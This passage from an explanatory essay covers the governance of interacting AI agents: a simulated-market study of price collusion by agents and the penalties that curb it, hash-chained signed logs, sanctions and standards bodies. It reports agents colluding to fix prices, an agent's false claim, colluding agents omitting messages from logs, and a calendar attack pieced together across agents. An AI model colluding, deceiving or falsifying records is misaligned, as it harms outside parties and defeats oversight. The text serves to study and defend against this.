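A firewall checks only the messages that reach one agent, so it would probably have missed the attack that pieced together the professor's calendar, in which each request was reasonable by itself. To catch it, someone would have had to notice that all the answers ended up with the same person.

Price-fixing is similar, because each company's decision can look normal alone. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether an outside authority can prevent it. In their simulated market, two companies' agents repeatedly chose how much of several products to make, and higher output lowered the price. The agents could both profit if each left some products to the other. The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

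- With no rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs.
- With a written ban in the agents' prompts, there was no reliable improvement.
- With enforcement, severe collusion occurred in 5.6% of runs.

For the last condition, the researchers published a list of permitted conduct, penalties and ways to regain good standing. One program looked for signs of collusion in the public market results, and another applied only the penalties on the list. Neither program changed the agents' decisions directly. The companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), attributes the difference to formal consequences, since a prompt can forbid an action without attaching any.

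This is good evidence that penalties can restrain agents whose principals profit from a breach. But the market was unusually easy to police because the evidence consisted of public numbers, whereas evidence of a deceptive conversation is private text that somebody first has to preserve and hand over.

### Signed records and later sanctions

Chugh and colleagues would have each agent keep a signed record of every conversation. A common way to make such a record tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) computes the fingerprint after the $n$th record $T_n$ as

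$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, H(T_n)),$$

where $\|$ joins two pieces of text. If someone alters the fifth record, the fifth fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. The owner of the log could still recompute the whole chain, so somebody else has to hold some of the fingerprints. In the insurance scheme, the agent's harness signs a fingerprint before each tool call and waits until the user's software has stored it.

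Such a log can show that nobody altered its entries, but not that it is complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore requires a second record that the agent doesn't write, such as a mail server's list of delivered messages. In a conversation, the other side's copy can serve this purpose. If Diego's agent deletes its false claim, the professor's agent still has the signed original. But if two agents collude, both may omit the same messages.

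Records can settle some disputes between agents but not others, as two cases in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) show. In one, a coordinating agent blamed a delay partly on a marketing agent that hadn't supplied its record, but the message log showed that nobody had asked it to. In the other, two agents investigating a security incident filed valid records but reached different conclusions about where it had started, and the records weren't enough to determine which agent was right.

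Tamper-evident records would also have helped after the July break-in at Hugging Face. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) reports that investigators found attempts to fake or alter transcripts. Storing fingerprints of the transcripts elsewhere would have made them harder to falsify, though it wouldn't have stopped the attack.

Suppose the professor loses a commitment because of Diego's false claim. A sanction could then work as follows:

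1. The professor's agent sends the signed message to the university, which runs the scheduling service.
2. The organiser confirms that the event was never cancelled, and the university asks Diego for his side.
3. If the university finds a breach, it withdraws his agent's right to propose meetings for a month.
4. Other agents' firewalls consult the university's list and refuse his proposals until the month is over.

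The sanction has to apply to Diego, because otherwise he could start another agent. This is why the first layer ties each agent to a known principal. The record proves only what his agent sent, and Diego may have made an honest mistake, so the university needs a person to judge his explanation.

Keeping all these records creates a privacy risk. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes Talea, a system in which an agent that joins late can reconstruct an earlier decision involving several suppliers from signed messages and a private record that links them. An intruder with the same access could do the same. Signatures make a leak worse, because Ines can no longer deny that a message about her diet came from her agent. A permanent log can also conflict with a norm that requires the recipient to delete what it received.

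One solution is for each side to keep its own messages and deposit only their fingerprints with the institution, then reveal a message if there is a dispute. Each fingerprint should include a random value, or someone could guess a short message such as "free on Wednesday" and check whether its fingerprint matches. But this scheme would have made the calendar attack harder to detect, because an institution with only fingerprints can't see that five requests belong together.

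### Who should make the rules

Chugh and colleagues leave open who decides what counts as a breach and what follows from it. Several groups have a claim:

| Rule-maker | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Principals | Know what they want to keep private | Can't bind anyone else's agent |
| Platforms | Can suspend an account at once | Have no power elsewhere, and may profit from more activity |
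| Model developers | Reach every agent that runs on their model | Don't control the other models in a conversation |
| Standards bodies | Can get competitors to use the same formats | Usually can't compel anyone |
| States | Can compel companies and protect outsiders | Move slowly, and their laws differ |

Most of the steps taken in 2026 concern technical standards. On February 17, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started its AI Agent Standards Initiative. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* explains that industry will lead the work and that the guidelines will be voluntary, though it also describes the initiative as the moment when agent risk becomes a compliance obligation.

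On October 27 NIST followed up with ten principles for agents' identities, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). Under these principles, people should be able to trace each agent to whoever launched it, revoke its access, and consult a record of its actions that the agent can't alter. The principles resemble parts of the social harness. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet them.

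A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents the protocol's move to the Agentic AI Foundation partly as a step towards neutral governance. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) would require tamper-evident audit records, although Zhao points out that a draft creates no legal duty. Flanagan's *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026) finds less direct duplication than one might expect between the IETF and the W3C, the web's main standards body.

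The European Union relies more on binding law. Its AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao notes that the law doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. An agent that only books dinners probably isn't high-risk, so the requirement wouldn't apply to it.

A sensible division would depend on who a breach harms. Principals can decide about their own information, and groups can choose their own quorum or time limit. Standards bodies are well placed to define signatures and record formats, because every agent must be able to read them. States have the strongest case for intervening when a breach harms someone outside the conversation, such as Ines's brother or the customers of two colluding companies, since the agents' principals may have no reason to protect them. The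 steps taken so far deal mainly with identity and logging, and none creates a body that would hear Diego's appeal if his agent lost access.
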